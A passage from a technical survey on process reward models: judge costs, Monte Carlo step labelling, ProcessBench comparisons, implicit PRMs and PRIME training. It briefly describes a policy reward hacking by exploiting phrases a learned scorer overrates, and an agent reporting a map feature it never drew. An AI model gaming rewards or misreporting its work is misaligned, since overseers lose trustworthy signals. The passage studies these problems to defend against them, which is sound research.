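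After caching, output accounts for 77% of the large judge's cost, so the next way to save money is to shorten that output. Cutting it from 200 tokens per step to 10 would lower the judge's cost from $26.57 to about $7 per update. The training-time judge in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a cached prompt, grades three criteria in each call and returns verdicts without explanations.

A single call can also return a score for every step. Twenty verdicts of 10 tokens each fit into the 200 tokens allowed for one call in the table, so dense feedback from a judge doesn't have to cost more than a single grade. *RubricEM* (2026) scores the stages of an agent's work this way, with one call per rollout. It estimates that its judge fees were 60–70% lower than those of an earlier system that sent the whole rollout again for each grading criterion. The prices in the table don't show whether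 a judge grades twenty steps as accurately in one call as in twenty.

### Reasoning, retries and waiting

Two calls at the same price per token can cost very different amounts. A general formula for the fee is

fee = rollouts × calls per rollout × retry factor × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

*SP^2DPO* (2026) includes the retry factor in its accounting because some calls fail and must be repeated. The number of output tokens is the least certain term. Many models reason at length before they answer, and Willison (2026), a developer who tracks model prices, warns that this makes prices per token a poor guide to the cost of a task. He reproduces a chart in which Haiku 5.5 costs about $0.04 per task at its low reasoning setting and $0.25 at a much higher one. If the small judge in the example wrote 2,000 tokens per rollout instead of 200, its cost would nearly triple.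 Long rollouts can also incur a surcharge, since Anthropic charges five times as much for a Haiku request whose prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, even if part of the prompt comes from the cache.

Idle GPUs can cost more than the judge's fee. If eight H100s wait 30 seconds per update for the small judge to finish, the idle time costs $0.20, compared with $0.06 for the judge. The same problem arose on a larger scale in *RubricEM*, where the main run used 32 H100s for a week, then dropped to 16 for another 13 days because calls to outside services had become the bottleneck. Keeping the other 16 for those 13 days without any speedup would have added about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $15,000 at the rent assumed here. Besta and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to send each rollout for scoring as soon as it is complete, while the policy is still generating the longer ones.

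The need for a quick answer also rules out most discounts. Anthropic charges half price for requests that it can process when it chooses. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible requests if it has two hours to complete them, and 40% off if it has eight. Ordinary GRPO can't make the next update until the scores arrive. If each of 1,000 updates used the full two hours, the run would spend 83 days waiting. A developer who uses a judge to label a fixed dataset for training a PRM can wait, so the discounts reduce F in that case.

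### What continuations cost

To get a *Monte Carlo* estimate, you sample continuations from a step and check how they end. This requires no scorer, and the compute goes into generating the continuations.

Suppose the software makes K evenly spaced cuts in a rollout of T tokens and samples k continuations at each. Assume that every continuation is as long as the text it replaces. After the first cut, nearly the whole rollout remains to be written, and after the last cut, hardly any. The two remainders add up to exactly T, and so do those of the second cut and the second-to-last. The average remainder is therefore T/2, and K cuts with k continuations each produce k × K × T/2 tokens:

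continuation tokens / rollout tokens = kK/2

Twenty steps have 19 boundaries between them. The start and end need no continuations, because the rest of the group provides the chance of success at the start and the outcome check provides the result at the end. With k = 4, the formula gives 4 × 19/2 = 38, so the policy generates 152,000 extra tokens for each 4,000-token rollout. That adds up to 19.5 million extra tokens per update, which take 32 minutes of GPU time.

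The formula closely matches measured shares. With five cuts and four continuations per cut, it gives 10 continuation tokens for every rollout token, so continuations make up 10/11, or 91%, of all the text generated. Singh and colleagues measured the same share. With one continuation per cut, the formula gives 71%, and they measured 70%. It would be less accurate for a policy that writes much longer endings after a mistake than after a sound step.

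The overhead of Monte Carlo estimates depends on the unit used to measure it. In the worked example, adding them multiplies the number of generated tokens by 39, the GPU time by about 20 and the operations by 10.5. The multiples differ because the policy never trains on the continuations, so each of those tokens takes 2N operations instead of 8N. For Singh and colleagues' setup, the operation count suggests that outcome-only GRPO should take 3.1 times as long as GRPO with Monte Carlo estimates when both generate the same number of tokens. They measured 0.43 hours for outcome-only GRPO and 0.14 hours for GRPO with the estimates on an H200 GPU, which is also a factor of 3.1. The match is partly luck, since counting operations ignores the slowness of decoding.

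At these prices, Monte Carlo estimates for a 7B policy cost less than a third as much as one call per rollout to the large judge. That ranking depends on the size of the policy, because a 70B policy would make the continuations roughly ten times as expensive, while the price of the judge calls would stay the same.

### When a trained scorer pays for itself

A PRM is cheap to run but costs F up front, whereas a judge costs almost nothing up front and more per rollout. The totals are equal when F + c_PRM × n = c_judge × n, so the PRM breaks even after

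n = F / (c_judge − c_PRM) rollouts

If the developer labels 100,000 rollouts for F with the Monte Carlo scheme above, the continuations take 422 GPU-hours and the rollouts take 11. Training adds 100 GPU-hours, using the low end of *REAL*'s figures, for a total of 533 GPU-hours, or $1,600. Running the PRM then costs about $0.0001 per rollout.

| Judge that the PRM replaces | Judge's cost per rollout | Updates until the PRM breaks even |
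|---|---|---|
| Small, one call per rollout | $0.0005 | 32,600 |
| Small, one call per step, with caching | $0.0029 | 4,500 |
| Large, one call per rollout | $0.040 | 313 |
| Large, one call per step, with caching | $0.21 | 60 |

The PRM would need 4.2 million rollouts to break even with the small judge at one call per rollout. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a very large run, used 5.3 million, so most developers who are happy with the small judge's scores have no financial reason to train a PRM. For developers who would otherwise use the large judge, the PRM pays for itself early in a run of ordinary length. The formula assumes the two sets of scores are equally useful, and a developer who knows that one scorer is better should be willing to pay more for it.

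Retraining changes the picture. If each round costs F_r and comes after every R rollouts, it adds F_r/R to the PRM's cost per rollout:

n = F / (c_judge − c_PRM − F_r/R)

If each round of retraining costs $400, a quarter of the original cost, and happens every 100 updates (12,800 rollouts), it adds $0.031 per rollout. The break-even point against one call to the large judge then moves from 313 updates to about 1,450. There is no break-even point against the small judge, because retraining alone costs more than any of the small judge's options.

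*DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to check claims by breaking them into questions. With a 32B judge on its own GPU, a training run took 120 hours on two GPUs, or 240 GPU-hours. The researchers then replaced the judge with eight small trained models of 400 million parameters each. Training these took about 24 GPU-hours, and each run then took 48. K runs therefore take 24 + 48K GPU-hours with the small models and 240K with the large judge, so the savings make up for the training time an eighth of the way through the first run. This happens early because the large judge occupied a whole GPU for all 120 hours. Retraining the small models for every run would still bring the total to only 72 GPU-hours per run, against 240. Average accuracy fell from 86.3 to 85.8, and by about one point on two tests from outside the training domain.

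All of these figures depend on prices that change within weeks. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's small model of the time, went from $1 for input and $6 for output in late June to $0.20 and $1.20 from 30 July. At the June price and the same GPU rent, the PRM would have broken even with one small-judge call per rollout after about 2,500 updates, compared with 32,600 now. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), the average price of a token fell 39% between October and November while GPU rents rose. Some of that fall may reflect customers switching to cheaper models, but lower fees and higher rents both make the judge cheaper relative to the PRM.

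## Getting step labels and training a process reward model

Step labels account for most of a PRM's fixed cost, including about four-fifths of it in the break-even example, where they came from sampled continuations. A developer can also pay people to label the steps or prompt a strong model to do it. The choice affects both the cost and what the finished PRM measures.

### From a solution to training data

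Before labeling steps, researchers have to decide where each one begins and ends. They usually split solutions at line breaks. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) first trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on its own line, which made this easy. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, they found that some solutions had a line break after every fragment, while others had several deductions in one paragraph. They deleted all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) ignored layout and split solutions by length, cutting a solution of average length into about 16 pieces. Their PRM still worked well, so the splits may not need to fall at logical boundaries.

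Each step then gets a label y, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. The PRM starts out as an ordinary language model. Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a small one that outputs a single number. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, kept the original layer and trained it to choose between two reserved tokens, one for steps with potential and one for steps without. Either way, the model produces a score r between 0 and 1 at the last token of each step, and training minimises

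L = − Σ [y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

where the sum runs over the labelled steps. In the pen problem, the first PRM gave the faulty fourth step a score of 0.06. With the correct label of 0, that step adds only 0.06 to the loss. With a mistaken label of 1, it would add 2.8, so a wrong label pulls hardest on a model that has judged the step correctly.

Labels can be *hard* (0 or 1) or *soft* (anything in between). Soft labels usually come from Monte Carlo estimates, where y is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The common rule for turning these into hard labels is generous, since a single success out of eight is enough for a 1. Here is how the pen solution might come out, with invented counts:

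| Step | Human label | Correct continuations out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4 (the mistake) | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step 5 has no human label because Lightman and colleagues' labellers stopped at the first error. Zhang and colleagues likewise delete everything after the first step labelled 0. The hard Monte Carlo labels place the first error one step too late, because one continuation corrected the bad multiplication.

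### What 800,000 human labels bought

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, had people label the steps of solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for MATH problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labellers produced nearly 1.09 million labels in all, but the dataset leaves out those used for quality control and those from tasks that a labeller could not finish. If each label took 20 seconds and labellers earned $30 an hour, both of which are guesses, all 1.09 million labels would have cost about $180,000, compared with $1,600 for the whole PRM in the break-even example.

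The labellers marked a step as positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. They could see the final answer but not a worked solution, since a worked solution might have biased them towards one route. To join the main phase, applicants had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time.

To get more from each label, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best PRM so far. The PRM must have scored at least one step in such a solution incorrectly. They retrained it between rounds and used the new version to choose the next solutions. In a smaller simulation, with a large PRM in place of the labellers, choosing solutions at random took about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same result.

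The step labels improved selection among finished solutions. For each of 500 test problems, the researchers sampled up to 1,860 solutions, multiplied each solution's step scores together, and submitted the solution with the highest product. This solved 78.2% of the problems. An ORM did worse however many solutions it had to choose from, even though its training set was about ten times as large. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM's choice among 100 solutions was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote.

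The two training sets contained different solutions, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions labeled by their large PRM, and step labels still beat outcome labels at every dataset size. They did not use any of these PRMs to train a policy, so their results are evidence about choosing between solutions and leave open how well human step labels work as a training reward.

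### Monte Carlo labels and the search for the first error

Wang and colleagues did without human step labels by defining a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer, so the only human input was the list of final answers. Two models each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH, which left about 440,000 solutions after removing duplicates. A third model, the *completer*, had 7 billion parameters and continued each solution eight times from the end of every step.

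When the resulting PRM, Math-Shepherd, was used to choose among 256 solutions by DeepSeek-67B to each problem, 47.0% of the 500 test problems were answered correctly, against 45.3% with an ORM and 45.4% with a majority vote. Wang and colleagues also used Math-Shepherd as the reward in PPO, scoring the solution at the end of every step. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an ORM supplied the reward.

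Sampling continuations from every step takes a lot of compute, as the kK/2 formula showed. Luo and colleagues avoid most of it by using binary search to find the first error. Suppose a solution with 16 steps reaches a wrong answer. They sample eight continuations from the end of step 8. If any of them reaches the correct answer, they treat the first half as sound and search the second half. Otherwise, they search the first half. The next test comes after step 4 or step 12, and after four tests only one step is left. This takes 4 × 8 = 32 continuations, while testing all 16 steps would take 128.

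The savings are smaller in practice, because a step-by-step search can stop at the first step from which no continuation succeeds. If the error is in step 3, it takes 24 calls, fewer than the binary search. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, measured the difference on 800 wrong solutions. The step-by-step search generated 76.7 million tokens and the binary search 42.5 million, a saving of 45%. Their own version, which starts at an earlier step on hard problems because errors tend to come early there, and stops sampling once it has enough correct continuations, used 27.3 million. Nearly all of the extra saving came from sampling less at each step, since the number of steps tested barely changed. Even so, labelling 50,000 steps took four A100 GPUs about 260 hours.

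Luo and colleagues' full method, OmegaPRM, also stores every continuation and searches the wrong ones for further errors. On the same computing budget, it produced 15 million labels where the exhaustive method produced 200,000. Binary search can explain only a small part of this 75-fold gain, and the rest comes from reusing text. Many of the labels therefore belong to solutions with the same opening steps, which makes them less varied than 15 million labels from separate solutions would be. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of the labels. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, decided against using this kind of search on large datasets because each test has to wait for the previous one, which makes the work hard to spread over many GPUs. They got comparable results from plain sampling.

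### Labels from a judge, and from a proof checker

Asking a strong model to check each step is simpler and doesn't require a known final answer. At the prices used earlier, checking 100,000 rollouts of 4,000 tokens, with one call per rollout, costs about $50 with a small commercial model or $4,000 with a large one, before bulk discounts. The Monte Carlo labels in the break-even example cost about $1,270.

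The labelling instructions define what the PRM will learn. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects besides mathematics, instructs the labelling model to sort steps into good, OK and bad. A good step has to be correct, fit the steps before it and be easy to verify. A step counts as bad if checking it would take detailed calculation or an obscure reference. A PRM trained on these labels will therefore give low scores to some steps that are correct but hard to check.

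Formal tools can also provide step labels when the reasoning can be translated into a form they can check. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), the earlier method FoVer took its labels from Z3 and Isabelle, two programs that check logical statements, but could not handle open-ended proofs. *LeanPRM* uses Lean to supervise a checker for proofs written in ordinary language.

Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, combined an LLM judge with Monte Carlo estimates. Their *consensus filtering* keeps a solution in the training set only if both methods place the first error at the same step. About 40% of their 860,000 solutions passed. The filter shortens training but doesn't reduce the labelling work, because both methods must first label every solution.

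### Which labels are best at finding errors

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics expertise marked the first error, if any, in each solution. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators agreed, adding a fourth and a fifth when the first three did not. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions. On the hardest problems, from Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the remaining solutions that contained an error. Human labels are therefore far from perfect on difficult mathematics, and the test leaves out the solutions that experts find most debatable.

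A PRM's prediction is the first step that scores below some cut-off, often 0.5. The test measures accuracy separately on solutions with an error, where the PRM has to name the exact step, and on solutions without one. It combines the two as

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a and b are the two accuracies. A PRM that never reported an error would be right about every sound solution and still get an F1 of 0.

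Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from each source. One of the two Monte Carlo sets covers the same solutions as the judge's labels, and the other is Wang and colleagues' published data. These are the F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
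| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |

Human labels gave the best overall results, with the smallest dataset. All the human labels came from MATH problems, but their lead over Monte Carlo labels was largest on the two Olympiad-level sets. Monte Carlo labels did best only on grade-school problems, which the completer can nearly always solve from a correct step.

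The order reversed when the same PRMs had to choose the best of eight solutions. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the seven benchmarks and the average over all seven:

| Selector | MATH | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 86.9 | 37.1 | 44.0 | 64.9 |
| Judge labels | 86.8 | 39.0 | 43.7 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo labels, Qwen | 87.6 | 41.9 | 43.6 | 65.9 |
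| Monte Carlo labels, Math-Shepherd | 86.5 | 36.8 | 41.6 | 64.3 |
| Majority vote | 87.1 | 41.2 | 44.4 | 66.2 |
| At least one of the eight correct | 92.0 | 49.3 | 59.6 | 74.7 |

The differences are small. Human and Monte Carlo labels give average scores one point apart, and Minerva Math alone accounts for about two-thirds of that gap. None of the four PRMs beat a majority vote, which needs no scorer.

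There is still good reason to expect some reversal, because best-of-eight selection counts only final answers, and models often reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. On ProcessBench, experts found an error in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A PRM that correctly marks such a solution down loses a point if it instead picks a solution with cleaner reasoning but a wrong answer. The PRM trained on human labels caught 38% of these hidden errors on average, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels caught 4%. Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the step scores for every PRM, which suits those trained on human labels. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels do better if only the last score counts, so the table, if anything, understates how well they can select.

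Sun and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Their PRM, trained on 50,000 automatic labels, was slightly better at selection than one trained on PRM800K for two of three models, but its F1 on ProcessBench was 35.5, compared with 41.1 for the other PRM. Selection accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a PRM can tell good steps from bad ones. A developer who wants dense feedback in training needs to know whether it can, so a test of locating errors is more relevant.

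On this benchmark, a PRM trained on the 40% of solutions that survived consensus filtering did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Zhang and colleagues then filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million and trained a 7B model that scored 73.5. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge used in the filter, scores 61.2 when prompted to find the errors itself. A small PRM can evidently outperform the model that helped label its data when a second, independent signal is used to remove some of the judge's mistakes.

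Step labels still matter in more recent work. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a PRM trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench. The paper's own method beat an ordinary supervised PRM, but Zhang and colleagues' PRM, which had many more step labels, was still the best overall.

### Why Monte Carlo labels are noisy

A Monte Carlo label describes what the completer can do from a given point, which depends on more than the step itself. Suppose the completer has a 10% chance of recovering from the bad multiplication in the pen problem. The probability that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, so the wrong step will get a hard label of 1 more often than not. Now suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the completer finishes it only 5% of the time. The probability that all eight continuations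 fail, giving the correct step a 0, is 0.95^8, or 66%.

Sampling 32 continuations lowers the chance of marking the correct step as wrong to 19%, but raises the chance of marking the bad multiplication as correct to 97%. Requiring more successes has the opposite drawback, because more correct steps get marked as wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from two successes in eight upwards, and the PRM got worse as the threshold rose.

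A stronger completer solves more problems from a sound step, but it is also better at noticing and repairing a mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels from PRM800K. Labels from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters were 65.5% accurate, and those from a general model with 32 billion were 63.1% accurate. Binary search can add more errors, because a single continuation from the midpoint that happens to reach the right answer despite an earlier mistake sends the search into the wrong half of the solution.

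This may also explain a disagreement over soft labels. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, against 63.3% with hard labels. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference on unfiltered data and a clear advantage for hard labels after consensus filtering. A soft label of 0.125 records that only one continuation recovered from step 4, which is useful information that the hard label discards. Once a judge has removed most such cases, most of the remaining variation in soft labels is between steps that are all correct.

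### Two ways to clean them up

Ding and colleagues first measure how often the completer solves each problem from scratch, using 64 or 128 attempts. They call this rate its *self-confidence*. On problems where it is high, they accept every step of a right-answer solution as correct and run continuations only for wrong-answer solutions. They also compute soft labels by dividing a step's success rate by the self-confidence, capped at 1. A success rate of 10% after a step gives a label of 0.125 if the self-confidence is 80%, and 1 if it is 10%. Only the last couple of steps before the apparent error get soft labels, because the true error is usually close by. All other steps keep hard labels.

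On ProcessBench, the share of solutions with a misplaced or missed error fell from 51.8% to 29.4% with a Qwen completer and from 56.2% to 19.1% with a Llama one. Ding and colleagues put the cost at 6% of ordinary Monte Carlo labelling. Their full set of 197,000 solutions took 374.5 GPU-hours to label, or about $1,100 at the rent assumed earlier. The PRM scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for PRM800K. That comparison is more informative than the 39.2-point gain the paper advertises, which is relative to the untrained base model prompted as a judge.

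Even that comparison makes the method look better than it is. On OlympiadBench, Ding and colleagues' PRM caught 44% of the real errors, against 36% for the PRM trained on human labels, but it recognised only 48% of the error-free solutions, against 87%. In training, it would therefore often penalise good work on hard problems. It was also better at detecting calculation errors (15 of 20) than logical ones (9 of 20).

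Xie and colleagues try to remove label errors caused by self-correction. A 7B judge checks every continuation that reached the right answer, and any that explicitly revised the step under test counts as a failure. With a general 7B completer, this raised label accuracy from 61% to 68%. They then train a PRM on the corrected labels and use it to score its own training data. Where the score differs from the label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score, then train again. They do this three times, lowering the threshold each time.

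On the same 128,000 solutions, average F1 rose from 30.4 with plain Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training. In one of the paper's examples, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The first PRM scored that step 89 out of 100, and the final one scored it 36.

This method takes more computation. The data contain about a million steps with eight continuations each, so the judge may have to read several million continuations, and there are four rounds of training instead of one. The relabelling also depends on the PRM being right more often than the labels it overrules, since otherwise it would add errors to the data. The gain was smaller when the PRM was used to select solutions. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the policy, the final PRM chose a correct solution from eight 75.9% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the first PRM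 and 75.8% for a majority vote. Xie and colleagues did not test the PRM as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### Outside mathematics

PRMs trained on mathematics also work on some related tasks. Lightman and colleagues' PRM outperformed both methods it was compared with on physics and chemistry exams. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using Ding and colleagues' PRM to choose among eight answers gave 39.4% accuracy, compared with 37.3% for a majority vote. Both tests involve written reasoning that ends in a definite answer, so they are fairly similar to mathematics.

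Agents are a harder case. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing PRMs on agents that analyse data by writing and running code. One PRM raised accuracy from 33% to 40% by choosing among 16 attempts, but none beat a majority vote. The PRMs missed what the paper calls silent errors, where the code runs without an error message but the result is wrong. In one example, an agent reported that it had drawn a buffer zone on a map, but the saved image didn't contain one. The PRMs also treated harmless exploration as a serious mistake, such as when an agent guesses a column name, gets an error message and then looks up the right name.

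To fix this, Qiu and colleagues trained a PRM with 4 billion parameters on about 7,000 examples from this domain. It has a third grade for mistakes that the agent can correct, and it can run code to inspect the data before it scores a step. It improved results by 11.3% on one data-analysis benchmark and 7.2% on another. So a PRM doesn't need many labels, but it does need access to the same information as the agent. Running code for every step makes it slower and more expensive than a PRM that only reads the steps.

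Outside mathematics, the reliability of the labels depends on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for models that search documents before they answer, using labels from the open model QwQ-32B. The researchers labelled 50 rollouts by hand and agreed with QwQ on 84% of the steps. They also had a stronger model check the labels and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a thought added anything new and useful. Only a tenth of the steps in the check were reasoning steps, so the 84% agreement is high partly because there were so few of them.

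Monte Carlo labels can work for code, where running a program takes the place of checking an answer. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) uses them to train a PRM for models that write software tests. Human reviewers checked 450 of the labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. They were probably more inclined to agree with existing labels than if they had labelled from scratch. Even so, 10% is well below the error rates Xie and colleagues measured in mathematics.

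## Getting step scores without step labels

Several methods try to get step scores from outcome labels alone. Others take them from a model's internal workings or from the token probabilities of a stronger model.

### Reading step scores from an outcome model

An ordinary ORM has a small scoring layer on top of a language model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, did without this layer and defined the score of a solution y as

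r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives the whole solution, π_ref(y) is its probability under a frozen reference copy, and β is a constant, set to 0.05 in the paper's experiments. The two models start out identical, so every solution initially scores 0. A function σ maps r into the range from 0 to 1, and training then applies the same loss as for a PRM with step labels, but only once per solution. The loss falls as the model makes right solutions more probable than the reference model does, and wrong ones less probable.

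The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. Adding the terms up to the end of step t gives a running total, q_t, and the score of the step is the change in that total:

step score = q_t − q_(t−1)

With invented ratios, the pen solution might come out like this:

| Step | π / π_ref for the step | Step score | Running total |
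|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | +0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 1.1 | +0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 1.2 | +0.009 | 0.019 |
| 4 (the mistake) | 0.05 | −0.150 | −0.131 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.035 | −0.166 |

The outcome label acts only on the last number in the table, and the step scores come for free. This is an *implicit PRM*.

It isn't obvious that the running total should mean anything halfway through a solution. Suppose the reference model completes a partial solution in every possible way, and we average π(y)/π_ref(y) over those endings. Each ending counts in proportion to its probability under the reference model, which cancels the same probability in the denominator. What remains are π's probabilities for the endings, and these add up to 1. The average is therefore just the ratio for the partial solution, or in terms of scores:

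q_t = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where E is the average over the reference model's endings. So q_t is an average of the final scores still to come, weighted towards the high ones. With a very large β it becomes the plain average, like a soft Monte Carlo label. With a very small β it becomes the best score among all endings, like a hard one.

The derivation assumes that the reward is this log ratio and that both models split text into the same tokens. It assumes nothing about training, so the identity holds even for two models that were never trained on mathematics problems. The identity therefore doesn't guarantee that q_t forecasts real success. That also requires r, the model's own score, to be accurate for endings absent from the model's training data. Yuan and colleagues argue that q_t should be more accurate than Monte Carlo labels because it lies between the soft estimate, which tends to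 be too low, and the hard estimate, which is too high. But a value between the two can still be wrong, and their bounds also use r in place of the real check.

The scores are also not probabilities of success. At the start of a solution, the identity requires exp(r/β) to average 1 over everything the reference model might write. On a problem that the reference model solves half the time, right solutions can have an average score of at most 0.05 × log 2, or 0.035, and σ(0.035) is only 0.51. The model therefore has to separate right solutions from wrong ones mainly by lowering the scores of the wrong ones.

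### What the implicit PRM saves

Yuan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, then trained implicit PRMs on the outcomes. For comparison, they applied Math-Shepherd's method, which generates continuations from every step, to the same data. Math-Shepherd's method took 38.6 to 38.8 times as many operations for data collection and training as the implicit PRM described above.

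The scorer that needed less compute was at least as good at choosing among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems. Averaged over three models that wrote the solutions, it chose correctly 48.4% of the time, against 47.8% for the Math-Shepherd version. A variant trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem, reached 50.4%. Ranking solutions by the probabilities of the original Llama model, with no reward training, gave 45.8%, only 2.0 to 4.6 points below the three trained scorers. On its own, the 48.4% scorer did not beat a majority vote, but weighting the votes by its scores improved the result.

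Further training the DPO version on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it. Yuan and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean step labels are useless, since the labels they used were noisy and there might be a better way to train on them.

An implicit PRM costs more to run than an ordinary one because the reference model has to read every solution too. For the 7B scorer in the earlier price example, the second reading would add about 1.5 cents per update. Yuan and colleagues found that they could sometimes leave out the reference model when ranking finished solutions, with little or no loss of accuracy.

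### PRIME: training the scorer alongside the policy

Reinforcement learning with an automatic check produces fresh outcome labels at every update, and an implicit PRM needs no other kind. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used those labels to keep the scorer up to date. Their method, PRIME, starts with three copies of one model, which serve as the policy, the PRM and the frozen reference. Each round has five parts:

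1. The policy writes several rollouts for each prompt, four in the main setup, and the check marks them right or wrong.
2. A filter removes some prompts on the basis of how many of their rollouts passed.
3. The PRM and the reference model read the remaining rollouts, which gives a score for every token.
4. The PRM trains on those rollouts, with the check's verdicts as labels.
5. The policy trains on an advantage that combines the verdict with the token scores.

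In its simplest form, the advantage of the token at position t is

A_t = outcome reward + sum of the token scores from t to the end

The main experiments used RLOO, an algorithm whose baseline is the average reward of the prompt's other rollouts. PRIME calculates the outcome part and the token part separately and then adds them.

Because the sum runs to the end of the rollout, it doesn't isolate a mistake as well as the step scores do. In the pen solution, the token scores contribute −0.166 to the start of step 1, −0.184 to the start of step 4 and −0.035 to the start of step 5, so the correct opening steps get nearly as much blame as the bad multiplication. As with GRPO, only successful rollouts that share the same opening can cancel some of that blame.

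PRIME still beat training on outcomes alone. After 240 updates to a 7B mathematics model, average test accuracy was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with RLOO using only the outcome check. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many updates. Each update took 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), almost entirely because of the PRM's training, so the total time to reach that reward fell by nearly half. PRIME needed no extra GPU memory, because the software moved the other models to ordinary memory while the PRM trained.

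PRIME still led by 3.7% over 800 updates, and by about 4.4% with 16 rollouts per prompt. The second result matters because sampling more rollouts is the obvious way to get more out of an outcome check. Cui and colleagues also tried PPO's value model, a learned critic, but it did not help.

Retraining the scorer is meant to limit reward hacking. Suppose the policy starts using a phrase that the PRM overrates. With a frozen PRM, each policy update makes the phrase more common. In PRIME, rollouts that contain the phrase and end in a wrong answer become training examples with a label of 0, which lowers the phrase's score. In experiments, a frozen PRM became steadily worse at telling right rollouts from wrong ones as the policy changed, while PRMs that were updated throughout training improved. First training the PRM on 500,000 extra solutions gave worse results than starting from the policy's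 own initial model. Cui and colleagues suspect that the extra solutions, which came from other models, were too different from the policy's own.

This protection covers only what the outcome check can detect. If the policy pads its work or reasons badly but gets the right answer, the label is still 1, and training teaches the PRM to score that work highly. Higher accuracy on whole rollouts also doesn't prove that the credit within them goes to the right tokens. A gradient test, described with the equal-compute comparisons, found no alignment for a PRIME-style reward.

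*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME is also restricted to pass/fail outcomes. Its own method trains the implicit PRM on pairs of rollouts, so it can use a graded reward to determine which of the two is better. It gives one score to each action an agent takes and uses the previous version of the policy as the reference.

### Giving every step the label of its solution

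An even simpler approach is to label every step with the solution's outcome, much as ORM training does with every token. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels all the steps correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong.

Like an ORM, the PRM can learn to tell steps apart only by comparing many solutions. Each solution is in effect one Monte Carlo continuation from each of its steps. One continuation gives a very noisy estimate of a step's score, and a PRM can learn the noise.

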